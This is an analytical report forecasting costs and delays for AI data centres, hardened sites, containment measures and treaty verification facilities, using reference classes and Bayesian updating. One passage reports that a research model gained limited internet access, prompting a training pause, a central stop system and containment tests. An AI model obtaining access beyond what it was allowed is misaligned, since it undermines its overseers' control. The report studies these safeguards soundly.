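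The answer changes if an institute needs its own computers. Britain's institute can use Isambard-AI, which avoids a second building project. An isolated 10-megawatt cluster for testing dangerous models would cost about $380 million at Epoch AI's rate for large sites, which is several times the British institute's starting budget. The actual cost would probably be higher because small sites lose economies of scale. An institute planning such a cluster should forecast it separately, as a secure data centre.

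### Data centres hardened against states

The usual scale for data centre security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five levels by the attackers that a company could keep from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: skilled individuals and small groups of professionals.
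- Level 3: organised criminals and company insiders.
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5: those states' highest-priority operations.

The RAND researchers thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that doing so would take years of development and help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has since begun to turn level 5 into detailed requirements so that AI companies have the option of reaching it within a few years. An owner who wants that option has to plan for it before construction starts.

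No company has shown that it runs a frontier data centre at level 5, and there is no reliable estimate of what one would cost. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that many of the necessary defences are part of the data centre itself and are expensive. A company that pays for them falls behind its competitors in the short run, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. If that is right, companies will build too few hardened sites unless governments pay or require them to.

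By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt site would cost 16% more in total if hardening added 50% to the cost of everything except servers and network equipment, and 32% more if hardening doubled that cost. Special chips or network equipment could raise the total much further, because servers and network equipment make up most of the cost.

The extra time might matter more. If vetting and inspections added a year to a two-year schedule, each site a company hardened would take 50% longer to build. That year would count as an overrun if the owner added the requirements halfway through construction instead of planning for them, and contractors would then also charge for the changes.

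Secure government buildings are the best available comparison, although nobody seems to have published overrun statistics for them. The US National Security Agency built a data centre in Utah that cost more than $1 billion. In October 2013 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that repeated electrical failures had delayed its opening by a year. Such failures could happen at any data centre. The American embassy in Moscow was delayed far longer. Construction began in 1979, American officials stopped the work in 1985 because of listening devices in the structure, and staff moved in only in 2000.

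Like other notorious projects, the embassy is a poor basis for forecasts, but it shows that a security failure during construction can delay a building by more than a decade. The risk is greatest where the structure itself must be secure, because an owner who loses confidence in it may have to rebuild it. The owner of a commercial data centre can fix a faulty cooling pipe by replacing only the pipe.

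A hardened data centre would also be less modular than an ordinary one. Companies can open an ordinary site hall by hall, but a partly finished secure site still has hundreds of builders on it, so the owner may have to keep the most valuable models elsewhere until the last contractors leave. Like ITER, the project would then go through a long period in which most of the money has been spent but the facility cannot yet do its main job.

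### Containment and monitoring inside companies

Companies can put other safeguards in place without a new building. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an example. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment.

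These changes took weeks or months, much faster than anything at ITER. They are closer to IT projects, which usually finish near their budgets but occasionally overrun enormously. An outsider cannot calculate an overrun for OpenAI's work without knowing its original budget and schedule.

Pausing training may have cost OpenAI more than the software did. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion, so leaving one idle for 11 days would waste about $256 million. OpenAI probably lost less per gigawatt, because a company can use the same chips to serve customers while training is paused. But a company that budgets only for engineers' salaries will miss part of the cost of containment.

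Systems of this kind also carry some of the risk that gives IT projects their fat tail of overruns. A central stop system has to work with every training job, type of chip and new piece of software. It may need to be updated when any of these change, and a mistake in it could halt every job. Companies can limit this risk by introducing the controls on one cluster at a time.

### Verifying agreements

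If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do this, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and reports from staff and whistleblowers. Much of the hardware still has to be built and tested. Some simpler tools exist, such as optional Nvidia software that can help establish which country a chip is in.

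No government has used a complete system to verify limits on AI, so forecasts again rely on analogy, this time with arms control. Inspections by people can start quickly. In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning their intermediate-range missiles, and inspectors began work in July 1988. But they were counting large objects at declared sites, which is easier than finding out what a computer is doing.

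Networks of instruments take longer to build. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests called for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Nearly three decades later, the organisation responsible has finished most but not all of them, and it can detect even small nuclear tests. The delay is only partly technical, since some stations are in countries that have not let the work go ahead. Unlike a tokamak, the network has been useful for years without its missing parts, because the stations work separately.

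Monitoring hardware for AI could follow either pattern. The first devices attached to existing chips would be first-of-a-kind, but mass production would make later ones cheaper and more reliable. Features built into new chips would have to wait for the next designs but could then spread quickly. If the world's AI capacity tripled every year and all new chips had the feature, two-thirds of capacity would have it after one year and 89% after two, even if nobody retired an old chip. The remaining 11% would equal all the capacity that existed when the first new chips arrived, which could be far too much to leave unmonitored.

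The hardest stage of a verification system to forecast is the one between a working prototype and a version that rival governments trust. Each government would want to inspect the design for hidden functions, and each might ask for changes after manufacturing had started. The comparison with ITER is fair here because the project would combine new technology with control divided among several governments. Any of them could delay it by refusing to approve a component or admit an inspector.

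## What forecast follows from a better choice of comparison?

A campus with one gigawatt of power for its servers might be planned at $40 billion and 24 months. If it already has a firm source of electricity, it has roughly even chances of staying within $44 billion and of finishing within 29 months. For an 80% chance of meeting each limit, its owner would need to allow about $53 billion and 40 months. Multiplying the plan by ITER's overruns would instead give $144–176 billion and at least 48 months.

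### The three steps

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* sets out reference class forecasting in three steps:

1. Find a sample of similar projects that have finished.
2. Work out how often they overran, and by how much.
3. Adjust the new project's estimate accordingly.

The adjustment is usually an uplift, a percentage added to the estimate. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives a 40% uplift for railways if investors accept a 50% risk of overrun, so a railway estimated at £4 billion gets a budget of £5.6 billion. Reducing the risk to 10% requires a budget of £6.7 billion. The method moves the central forecast towards the average of past projects and widens the range around it.

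Optimism can return in the third step. Suppose the campus's managers accept the nuclear P80 uplift of 202%, which gives a budget of $121 billion, but argue that their team is good enough to halve the uplift. The budget then falls by about $40 billion, to about $80 billion, based only on their confidence. The Swiss study therefore requires hard evidence for any such change. For a campus, that could be a signed grid agreement with a date, turbines already in production, or an identical site that opened on time.

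An uplift also cannot correct an estimate that was too low. Britain's transport department used the method to set the risk allowance for HS2, a high-speed railway. The previous government had budgeted £35–45 billion in 2019 prices, and in May 2026 the transport secretary put the cost at £87.7–102.7 billion. Budzier (2026), in *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable?*, blames a starting estimate kept low by immature designs, long lists of exclusions and hopeful assumptions. Budzier runs the firm that supplied the forecast, so he has a reason to blame the estimate, and according to an official review, the chosen allowance was too low as well. But his arithmetic is right. If an honest estimate for the campus were $50 billion and its promoters announced $40 billion, a 13% uplift would give only about $45 billion.

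The $40 billion in this example includes no reserve for overruns, so an uplift does not count the same risk twice.

### How accurate is the method?

Reference class forecasting has usually been more accurate than ordinary estimates, especially early in a project, though many of the tests are small. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared it with two common methods, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management. Monte Carlo simulation draws random costs and durations for a project's tasks many times and adds them up. Earned value management extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time.

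*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a review for Britain's transport department, reports that that test covered 56 construction projects. The cost forecasts were best when the reference class contained only projects by the same company.

The review also describes a study of 420 Turkish buildings. Researchers calculated uplifts from three-quarters of the buildings and tested them on the rest. The method did best on estimates made before design, but simple regression was more accurate on estimates made after design. A model that linked overruns to their causes also outperformed the uplift method on Saudi infrastructure projects. *Referenzklasse Vorhersage in Icelandic Infrastruktur Projekts* reports inconclusive results for Icelandic roads.

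Most such studies apply the method to finished projects, but Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, looked at budgets that governments had approved. Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. The average overrun was 38% in an earlier Treasury study of 50 projects, and 5% for 39 transport projects approved later. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the method raises budgets. A project that costs £138 million overruns a £100 million budget by 38%, but a £131 million budget by 5%. The Treasury study also covered public projects in general, not just transport, so the two groups may not be comparable.

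A more informative test is whether projects met their budgets as often as planners intended. British planners aimed for 50%, and 62% of projects met their budgets. American planners, who used Monte Carlo simulation, aimed for 70%, but only 53% of their 68 projects did. There were so few British projects that the difference could easily be chance, but the American shortfall is too large for that. One British project overran by 176%, and Park's data exclude cancelled projects.

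Park also lists objections to the method. Managers may spend a generous budget because they have it, and planners who expect an uplift may lower their first estimate. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) studies a Danish project of 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives despite using the method, and concludes that attempts to remove bias from estimates are futile. One project is weak evidence for such a general claim, and the British results count against it.

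### The reference class problem

Every project belongs to many classes, and each class can give a different forecast. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this as the problem of the reference class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes him but argues that this is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models. If that is right, the campus has no single true chance of overrunning, and a forecaster should look for the class that predicts best.

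The campus is a building project, a computing project and a power project at once. Applying the nuclear uplifts and those from the British review to the whole plan gives these results:

| Reference class | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear projects | $67 billion | $121 billion | 34 months | 49 months |
| Buildings | $45 billion | $74 billion | 25 months | 40 months |
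| Bridges and tunnels | $48 billion | $65 billion | 25 months | 34 months |
| IT projects | $40 billion | $60 billion | 24 months | 38 months |

The choice of reference class affects the cost forecast more than the schedule forecast. The highest P80 cost is twice the lowest, while the highest P80 time is less than 1.5 times the lowest.

Researchers faced a similar choice in the Swiss study of an underground store for nuclear waste, which is both a nuclear project and a kind of mine. The median cost overrun was 0% for deep mines and 67% for nuclear projects. Finished waste facilities had overruns similar to those of nuclear plants and significantly larger than those of deep mines, so the researchers used the nuclear class. This gave a P50 cost of about 14 billion Swiss francs, compared with little more than 8 billion using the median for deep mines.

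Projects that share a label such as "light rail" can still be grouped in different ways. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"* (2026) describes a study that regrouped American transit projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and type of train, and the uplifts changed with the grouping. A forecaster should therefore publish the results for several reasonable classes, as in the table above, and explain the choice between them.

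A very narrow comparison class would be ideal if it had enough members. Oxford Global Projects considers 20–30 similar projects enough and fewer than 20 too few. Epoch AI expected five sites to reach a gigawatt in 2026, but only three seem to have done so by early December. The best available approach is to split the campus into parts and find a suitable class for each.

### What the campus might cost

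About 32% of the campus's cost, or $12.8 billion, is for things other than servers and network equipment. If that part overran by 50%, the total would rise by 16%, to $46.4 billion. A forecaster who applied the same 50% to the whole budget would predict $60 billion.

Buildings are probably the best class for this part. The British review's 149 examples include offices and stations, but also museums and concert halls, which are more bespoke than data halls. However, a large AI site may need its own power station, which few museums do. The class's uplifts of 13% and 84% give a P50 of $14.5 billion and a P80 of $23.6 billion.

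The other $27.2 billion buys computing hardware, mostly servers. The main risk is that prices change before the owner orders, and a fixed-price contract would remove most of that risk. Nobody seems to have published a reference class for purchases of this size, so this forecast's uplifts of 5% for the P50 and 15% for the P80 are judgements. The P80 uplift is slightly more than the 12% rise that the Carnegie researchers' tariff assumptions implied. If the owner switches to a newer and more expensive chip, the extra computing power should count as a change of scope.

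If the facility and hardware costs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions, their total has a P50 of about $44 billion and a P80 of about $53 billion, in constant prices. These differ from the sums of the separate P50s ($43 billion) and P80s (about $55 billion) because percentiles generally don't add. The total's P80 is lower than the sum because the facility and the hardware are unlikely to both overrun badly unless they share a cause.

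The next table starts from the P50 assumptions and changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Hardware costs 10% less than planned, instead of 5% more | −$4 billion |
| Hardware costs 30% more than planned | +$7 billion |
| The facility overruns by 84%, instead of 13% | +$9 billion |
| The facility overruns by 202%, the nuclear P80 | +$24 billion |
| The hardware overruns by 202% | +$54 billion |

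The most important assumption is therefore that servers do not overrun like a nuclear plant. This assumption also makes the forecast more favourable to the campus, so it needs hard evidence. There is good evidence that servers are a standard factory product, but little on what buyers finally pay for them.

### How long the campus might take

A campus needs its buildings, computers and power before it can run, so the slowest of the three sets the opening date. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being ready within 24 months. If the three are independent, the chance that all are ready by then is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If each still has an 80% chance but a shared cause, such as a shortage of electricians, makes them succeed or fail together more often, the chance that all are ready is higher, up to 80%.

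Power is often the slowest part of a data centre project. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical time to build a data centre at 18–36 months and the grid operator's side of the work at 5–10 years. *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives 4–8 years for a new transmission line and reports that more than 20% of planned data centre capacity worldwide is at risk of a late connection.

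The table shows when a developer would have to order the main equipment to have it within 24 months of breaking ground. The lead times for power-plant turbines come from *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026). All other lead times come from *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026).

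| Item | Lead time | Latest order, relative to the start of construction |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 9–15 months | 9–15 months after |
| Small gas turbines | 18–24 months | 0–6 months after |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 12–57 months | From 33 months before to 12 months after |
| Main transformers | 36–52 months | 12–28 months before |
| Grid connection | 48–60 months | 24–36 months before |
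| Power-plant gas turbines | 4–7 years | 2–5 years before |

These dates leave no time for installation or testing. The wait for a grid connection also varies widely by location. Song and colleagues give seven years in Virginia, five in Atlanta, two and a half in Dallas, and ten in both Amsterdam and Tokyo. These waits begin at the planning stage, so a developer who applied in Atlanta three years before construction could still have power in time.

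Ghosh and colleagues propose opening a campus in phases. It would start running on small gas turbines and batteries at about 24 months, receive its main transformer at about 36 months, and connect to the grid at 48–60 months. The transformer date looks optimistic because 36 months is the shortest lead time they give for one. The generator order would also be very large. One of their examples combines 6 turbines and 20 gas engines to produce 340 megawatts. The campus would need 1.2–1.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, or roughly four such sets before any spares.

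Solar panels and batteries are another way to avoid the queue for power. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, an off-grid solar design is the cheapest option in 85% of American locations when the model counts the computing lost while waiting for power. The share falls to 55% if gas plants become available faster.

Builders have finished sites much faster than the four years or more that lead times alone would suggest for a gigawatt campus. Abilene took about 30 months from land clearing to a gigawatt of total power, and Colossus 2 took less than 16. Their builders must have ordered early or found other sources of power. Lead times are therefore most useful for checking whether a particular site has a believable plan for its electricity.

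If a campus gets its power, 28 months is a reasonable P50 and 36 months a reasonable P80. The P50 allows for a four-month delay, similar to the one at Abilene. The P80 is the top of the construction range given by Song and colleagues. It allows for a 12-month delay, which is between the average slip of about six months in SynMax's data and the P80 for buildings. If the campus's power plan fails, the forecast is at least 48 months, the shortest lead time for a grid connection in the table.

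How likely the power plan is to fail then has a large effect on the result:

| Chance that the power plan fails | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 months | 36 months |
| 10% | 29 months | 40 months |
| 20% | 31 months | 48 months or more |
| 30% | 33 months | 48 months or more |

These figures assume that ordinary delays also follow a lognormal distribution. The forecast of 29–40 months comes from the 10% row, which suits a site with signed contracts for power and equipment. A typical announced project belongs lower in the table. The chance of failure affects the schedule more than any other assumption. Raising that chance from 10% to 20% adds at least eight months to the P80.

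### Revising the forecast

A forecaster can update these chances as the campus meets or misses its milestones. Suppose the plan is to have the main transformers on site by month 12. As an illustration with invented percentages, suppose also that 90% of the campuses that will get their power meet this milestone, compared with 30% of those whose power plan will fail.

Of 1,000 such campuses, 900 get their power, and 90 of those miss the milestone. The power plan fails at the other 100, and 70 of those miss the milestone. So the power plan fails at 70 (44%) of the 160 campuses that miss it. If a campus misses the milestone, its P50 rises from 29 to 40 months. If it meets the milestone, the chance that its power plan fails drops below 4%, and its forecast improves to 28 months at P50 and 37 at P80.

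This is Bayesian updating, and Oxford Global Projects recommends combining it with reference classes. The evidence is encouraging but limited. One test used a hypothetical bridge, and another used eight car-manufacturing plans. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) reports stable forecasts from 10,000 simulated runs, but it used benchmark schedules instead of real building sites.

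Forecasts should also become narrower as planning advances. In the British review, the P80 cost uplift for buildings falls from 145% at the first business case to 101% at the second and 84% at the last, while the P50 stays at 13%. The P80 uplifts for railways, roads, bridges and tunnels fall by exactly the same number of percentage points. This suggests the researchers applied one correction to all of them, which is weaker evidence for the pattern than four separate measurements would be.

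### Allowing for extreme overruns

The P80 is a sensible budget, but it doesn't show how bad the remaining 20% of outcomes could be, and with a fat tail they can be very bad. Among nuclear projects, half of those that overrun by more than 202% go on to exceed 281%, and half of those exceed 427%. On a $40 billion budget, going from 202% to 281% would add $32 billion, and going from 281% to 427% would add another $58 billion. Managers of a project that has passed its P80 should not assume that any further overrun will be small.

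Oxford Global Projects leaves out the best and worst 5% of projects to make its averages more stable. This lowers the average overrun for IT projects to 42%, compared with 80% in the similar dataset that Flyvbjerg and colleagues analysed without trimming. However, trimming also omits the cases most likely to ruin an owner.

The owner of the campus should therefore examine the worst cases separately, for instance by asking whether it would survive if the facility cost three times its budget, or if the site had no power for four years. If it would not, it could order the servers in batches and commit to each batch only once there is power for it. Less of the $27 billion would then be at risk, though a long delay would be no less likely.

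### A first-of-a-kind verification facility

ITER deserves more weight in a forecast for an international facility to develop and test equipment for verifying an AI treaty, because that facility would also be novel and under divided control. Suppose governments plan to spend $2 billion on the facility and open it in five years.

Finding a reference class is harder for the verification facility. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* says that reference-class forecasting does not apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs. A strict reading would rule out any such forecast for the facility. A mixture of classes, like the one Woodruff and colleagues describe for Britain's prototype fusion plant, seems a reasonable substitute if the ranges are wide.

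| Comparison | Cost, P50 | Cost, P80 | Time, P50 | Time, P80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT projects | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 5 years | 8 years |
| Nuclear projects | $3.3 billion | $6.0 billion | 7 years | 10 years |
| Two-thirds nuclear, one-third IT | About $2.8 billion | About $5.5 billion | About 7 years | About 9.5 years |

Applying ITER's multiples would give a cost of $7.2–8.8 billion and a schedule of at least ten years. In the mixed class, the chance of costing at least $7.2 billion is about one in ten, and the chance of taking ten years or more is roughly one in six. Governments should plan for such an outcome without treating it as the most likely one. CERN's Large Hadron Collider, for example, overran its budget by only about 18%.

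The weights in the mixture are a judgement, and they matter because the P80 cost would be twice as high with the nuclear class alone as with IT projects alone. A working prototype would justify giving more weight to IT projects. If governments were still arguing about who could inspect the design, the nuclear class should get more weight.

These figures exclude the negotiations before construction and the chance that a government rejects the finished equipment. The datasets mostly omit projects that never came into use, so a planner should estimate the risk of rejection separately. If that risk were 30%, the facility's chance of opening within its P80 schedule and winning acceptance would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

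## How much would late data centres slow AI development?

If every large data centre opened six months later than expected, AI models of a given ability would probably arrive about three months later. The delay to models would be shorter because chips and algorithms keep improving while the buildings are unfinished. One late site would matter a lot to the company that planned to use it, but little to the field.

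### How long a training run takes

A gigawatt site takes a year or more to build, while training a model takes months. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is still that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 500 trillion trillion operations. An H100 chip can do about a thousand trillion operations a second, and typically achieves 30–40% of that in training. At this rate, training Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s would have taken five to six months.

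The cost can be estimated from the power the chips use. In the first phase of xAI's Colossus 1, 100,000 H100s had about 139 megawatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's rate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, using them for five to six months would cost roughly $500–600 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. By the same method, using all of Colossus 2 for half a year would now cost about $5 billion.

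A late data centre can delay a model by less time than the data centre itself is delayed. Suppose a company plans a six-month training run on a new site with a million chips, and the site opens six months late. If the company waits, its model will be six months late. But it could start on schedule at an older site with half a million chips, do half the work there during the six-month delay, and move the partly trained model when the new site opens. The other half would take three months, so the model would be three months late.

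Problems with chips, rather than a late data centre, have delayed at least one prominent model. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. According to Epoch AI, xAI first tried to work with Oracle's cloud business, then bought its own chips and built Colossus 1 in 122 days so that it could start training Grok 3 sooner. Companies rarely disclose which model they planned to train at which site, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a late data centre delayed a model.

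### How fast the largest sites are growing

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. The trend is based on only ten records, and after allowing for errors in them, growth could plausibly be between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

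Extending the trend to the end of November 2026 gives about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Colossus 2, the largest site, has an estimated 1.475 million, so the record capacity has stayed close to its trend so far despite delays at individual sites.

If every site slipped by six months, the largest one on a given date would have 45% less capacity than the trend predicts (1 − 2^(−6/7)). With a twelve-month slip, it would have 70% less. In both cases, capacity would then keep growing at the old rate, six or twelve months behind the trend.

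These figures assume that the chips are as late as the buildings. The power capacity of the largest site doubles only every ten months, and the rest of the growth in computing power comes from chips that do about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar mixture in earlier systems, where the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year.

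An owner whose building is late can fill it with newer chips, which makes up for some of the lost capacity. If buildings slipped by six months while chips improved on schedule, capacity would be 34% below the trend, compared with 45% without the newer chips. For a twelve-month slip, it would be 56% below instead of 70%. The effect is large when a new generation of chips arrives during the delay. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* projects that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, will have about 1,100 H100 equivalents per megawatt in the buildings due at the end of 2026, and about 2,500 in those due a year later.

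### Why growth might slow down

Delays would slow AI development more if they grew with project size. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that they will, because each larger investment in computing depends on something slower to build. A company can rent chips for a small run almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years, and an investment of $300 billion might require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years.

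The argument also assumes that investors are cautious. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because they don't know what it will earn. If they expand in steps and wait for the results of each one, longer lead times also delay every later step.

Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of computing, which was growing 2.2-fold a year and would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, it would get there around 2035. The five-year delay makes sense if each 2.2-fold increase starts only after the last one is finished. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so each takes about four months longer than the one before.

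The table applies the same reasoning to the largest site. An extra year per tenfold increase is an extra 3.6 months per doubling, so successive doublings would take 7, 10.6, 14.2 and 17.8 months. Capacity is shown as a multiple of today's.

| Years from now | On trend | All sites six months late | All sites twelve months late | Lead times keep growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
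| 2 | 11 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 35 | 20 | 11 | 9.4 |

In the first year, growing lead times do less harm than a six-month slip, but by the third year they do more harm than a twelve-month slip. A forecaster who looked only at next year's sites could easily miss the problem.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Near the end of its argument, Epoch AI puts the added lead time at eight months per tenfold expansion instead of a year, and says four months is plausible. At four months, the largest site would still grow about 17-fold in three years. The argument also applies more directly to a company's total computing than to one site or one training run.

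Investors have been less cautious than the argument assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on computing is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The evidence on the physical half of the argument is mixed. SynMax found that American data centres that break ground are being finished faster than before. However, some of the largest planned sites have fallen behind schedule.

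### Does Colossus 2 still have no successor until late 2027?

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that no site would clearly exceed Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend soon afterwards, when Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana were due. The first projection still holds, but the projected return to the trend does not.

| Site | Projection in June 2026 (H100 equivalents) | Latest projection |
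|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million in July 2026 | 1.8 million in early 2027 |
| Goodnight, Texas | 2.0 million in October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.5 million in November 2027 | 2.3 million in November 2027 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 3.7 million in January 2028 | 2.8 million at the end of 2028 |

Colossus 2 is also expanding, so Goodnight and Cedar Rapids would be only 10–25% larger, which is within the error of the estimates. The first much larger site would be Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 4.5 million H100 equivalents in spring 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*.

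Some of these changes have causes other than construction problems. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that the cut at Cedar Rapids came with a switch from Rubin chips to older B300s for about half of the expected chips. At Hyperion, the obstacle is power. Satellite images from September showed three finished buildings, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* lists no capacity until the end of 2028, when two gas-fired plants should be ready.

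On the old trend, the largest site would have about 4.5 million H100 equivalents in November 2027, twice the projection for Cedar Rapids. That puts the projected record for largest site about seven months behind the trend. The Wisconsin site would be about six months behind when it opens, so until then the projections look more like a steady delay than slower growth. If no larger site opened by the end of 2028, the delay would grow to about 14 months.

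The power figures also suggest a slowdown. The three record-setting sites due in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. A line with a break fits the data better than a straight one, and after the break power doubles only every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence at most. The projections for 2028 may also be too low, because a fast builder could still start a larger site in 2027 and finish it in time.

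### Ways around a late site

When a site is late, companies can keep developing models in several ways, such as using another site. Without Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, the largest today would be Abilene, which has 31% less capacity. A six-month delay at every site would reduce the largest site's capacity by more than that.

A company can also spread a training run over several sites. Google has clusters of campuses around Omaha and Columbus, and Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across campuses as a growing focus of the industry. Epoch AI considers this uncommon and says companies have demonstrated it only below the frontier. The network between sites also adds points of failure. In 2025 Epoch AI thought companies would not need to split runs between sites for two years, because it expected the largest run in late 2027 to use about 2.5 million H100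 equivalents and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to have twice that many. The latest projections have no single site reaching 2.5 million by then, so a run of that size would have to use several sites or last longer.

A company could also take computing away from customers. Suppose it plans to have 100 units of computing and use 20 for its largest run, but late sites leave it with 55. It can still do the run, but its other work must shrink from the planned 80 units to 35. That would be costly, although efficiency gains would replace some of the loss. The industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

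Better algorithms also help, because they reduce the computing needed for a given result. But researchers find them by running experiments, which also need chips. Researchers' coding agents need computing too, and the value of their use at OpenAI was recently doubling about every month. A shortage of computing could therefore now slow the researchers as well as the training runs.

### Why power and construction may still bind

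Most of these remedies work best when only a few sites are late. If a shortage of transformers or turbines delays every site, there is no spare one to move to. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that only half of those will reach their planned power. That would leave 25% of the planned power in use. Many of the proposals are speculative, so the forecast is weak evidence about sites under construction.

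Demand for power is also rising quickly. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, jointly forecast that a single leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. The largest site now has 1.2 gigawatts of IT power, and the largest in Epoch AI's projections will have about 2.3 gigawatts.

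A company can make up for a late data centre by taking computing from other uses, but only for a while. The computing used in frontier training grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If a company's total computing grew 2.5-fold a year and its largest training run grew fivefold, the run's share of the total would double every year. Starting from 10%, the run would need all of the company's computing after a little over three years. After that, a late data centre would delay training directly.

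### What a forecaster should change

Forecasts that extend past trends in AI already include ordinary delays, because the seven-month doubling time is based on the dates when sites opened. They need a correction only for delays longer than those of the past. A forecast based on companies' announced dates needs a correction for the full expected delay.

How much late data centres would delay AI depends on how much of AI progress comes from computing. As a round assumption, suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. Computing grows 3.3-fold a year, so each would contribute about half of the progress. If data centres are six months late but algorithms keep improving at the same pace, a given level of ability arrives about three months late. If the lack of chips also sets algorithms back six months, it arrives six months late. Newer chips in the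 late data centres would shorten both delays by about a third.

| Effect | Sites six months late | Sites twelve months late |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the largest site on a given date | 34–45% lower | 56–70% lower |
| Delay to a given ability, algorithms unaffected | 2–3 months | 4–6 months |
| Delay to a given ability, algorithms slowed equally | 4–6 months | 8–12 months |

If data centres are late, a reasonable central correction is to push forecasts of AI development back by half the delay, so a six-month delay adds three months. The correction should be larger for a forecast about the single biggest training run, which has the fewest substitutes for a large site, and close to zero if only one company's site is late.

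If lead times keep growing, the gap widens each year, so a fixed correction is wrong. In the growth table above, the largest site falls about 2 months behind the trend after one year, 7 months after two and 13 after three. Halving those figures gives delays to AI progress of about 1, 3 and 7 months. The sites due in 2028 will be the first good test of which correction to use. If they open on time and larger ones soon follow, the curve has only shifted and a fixed correction is appropriate.
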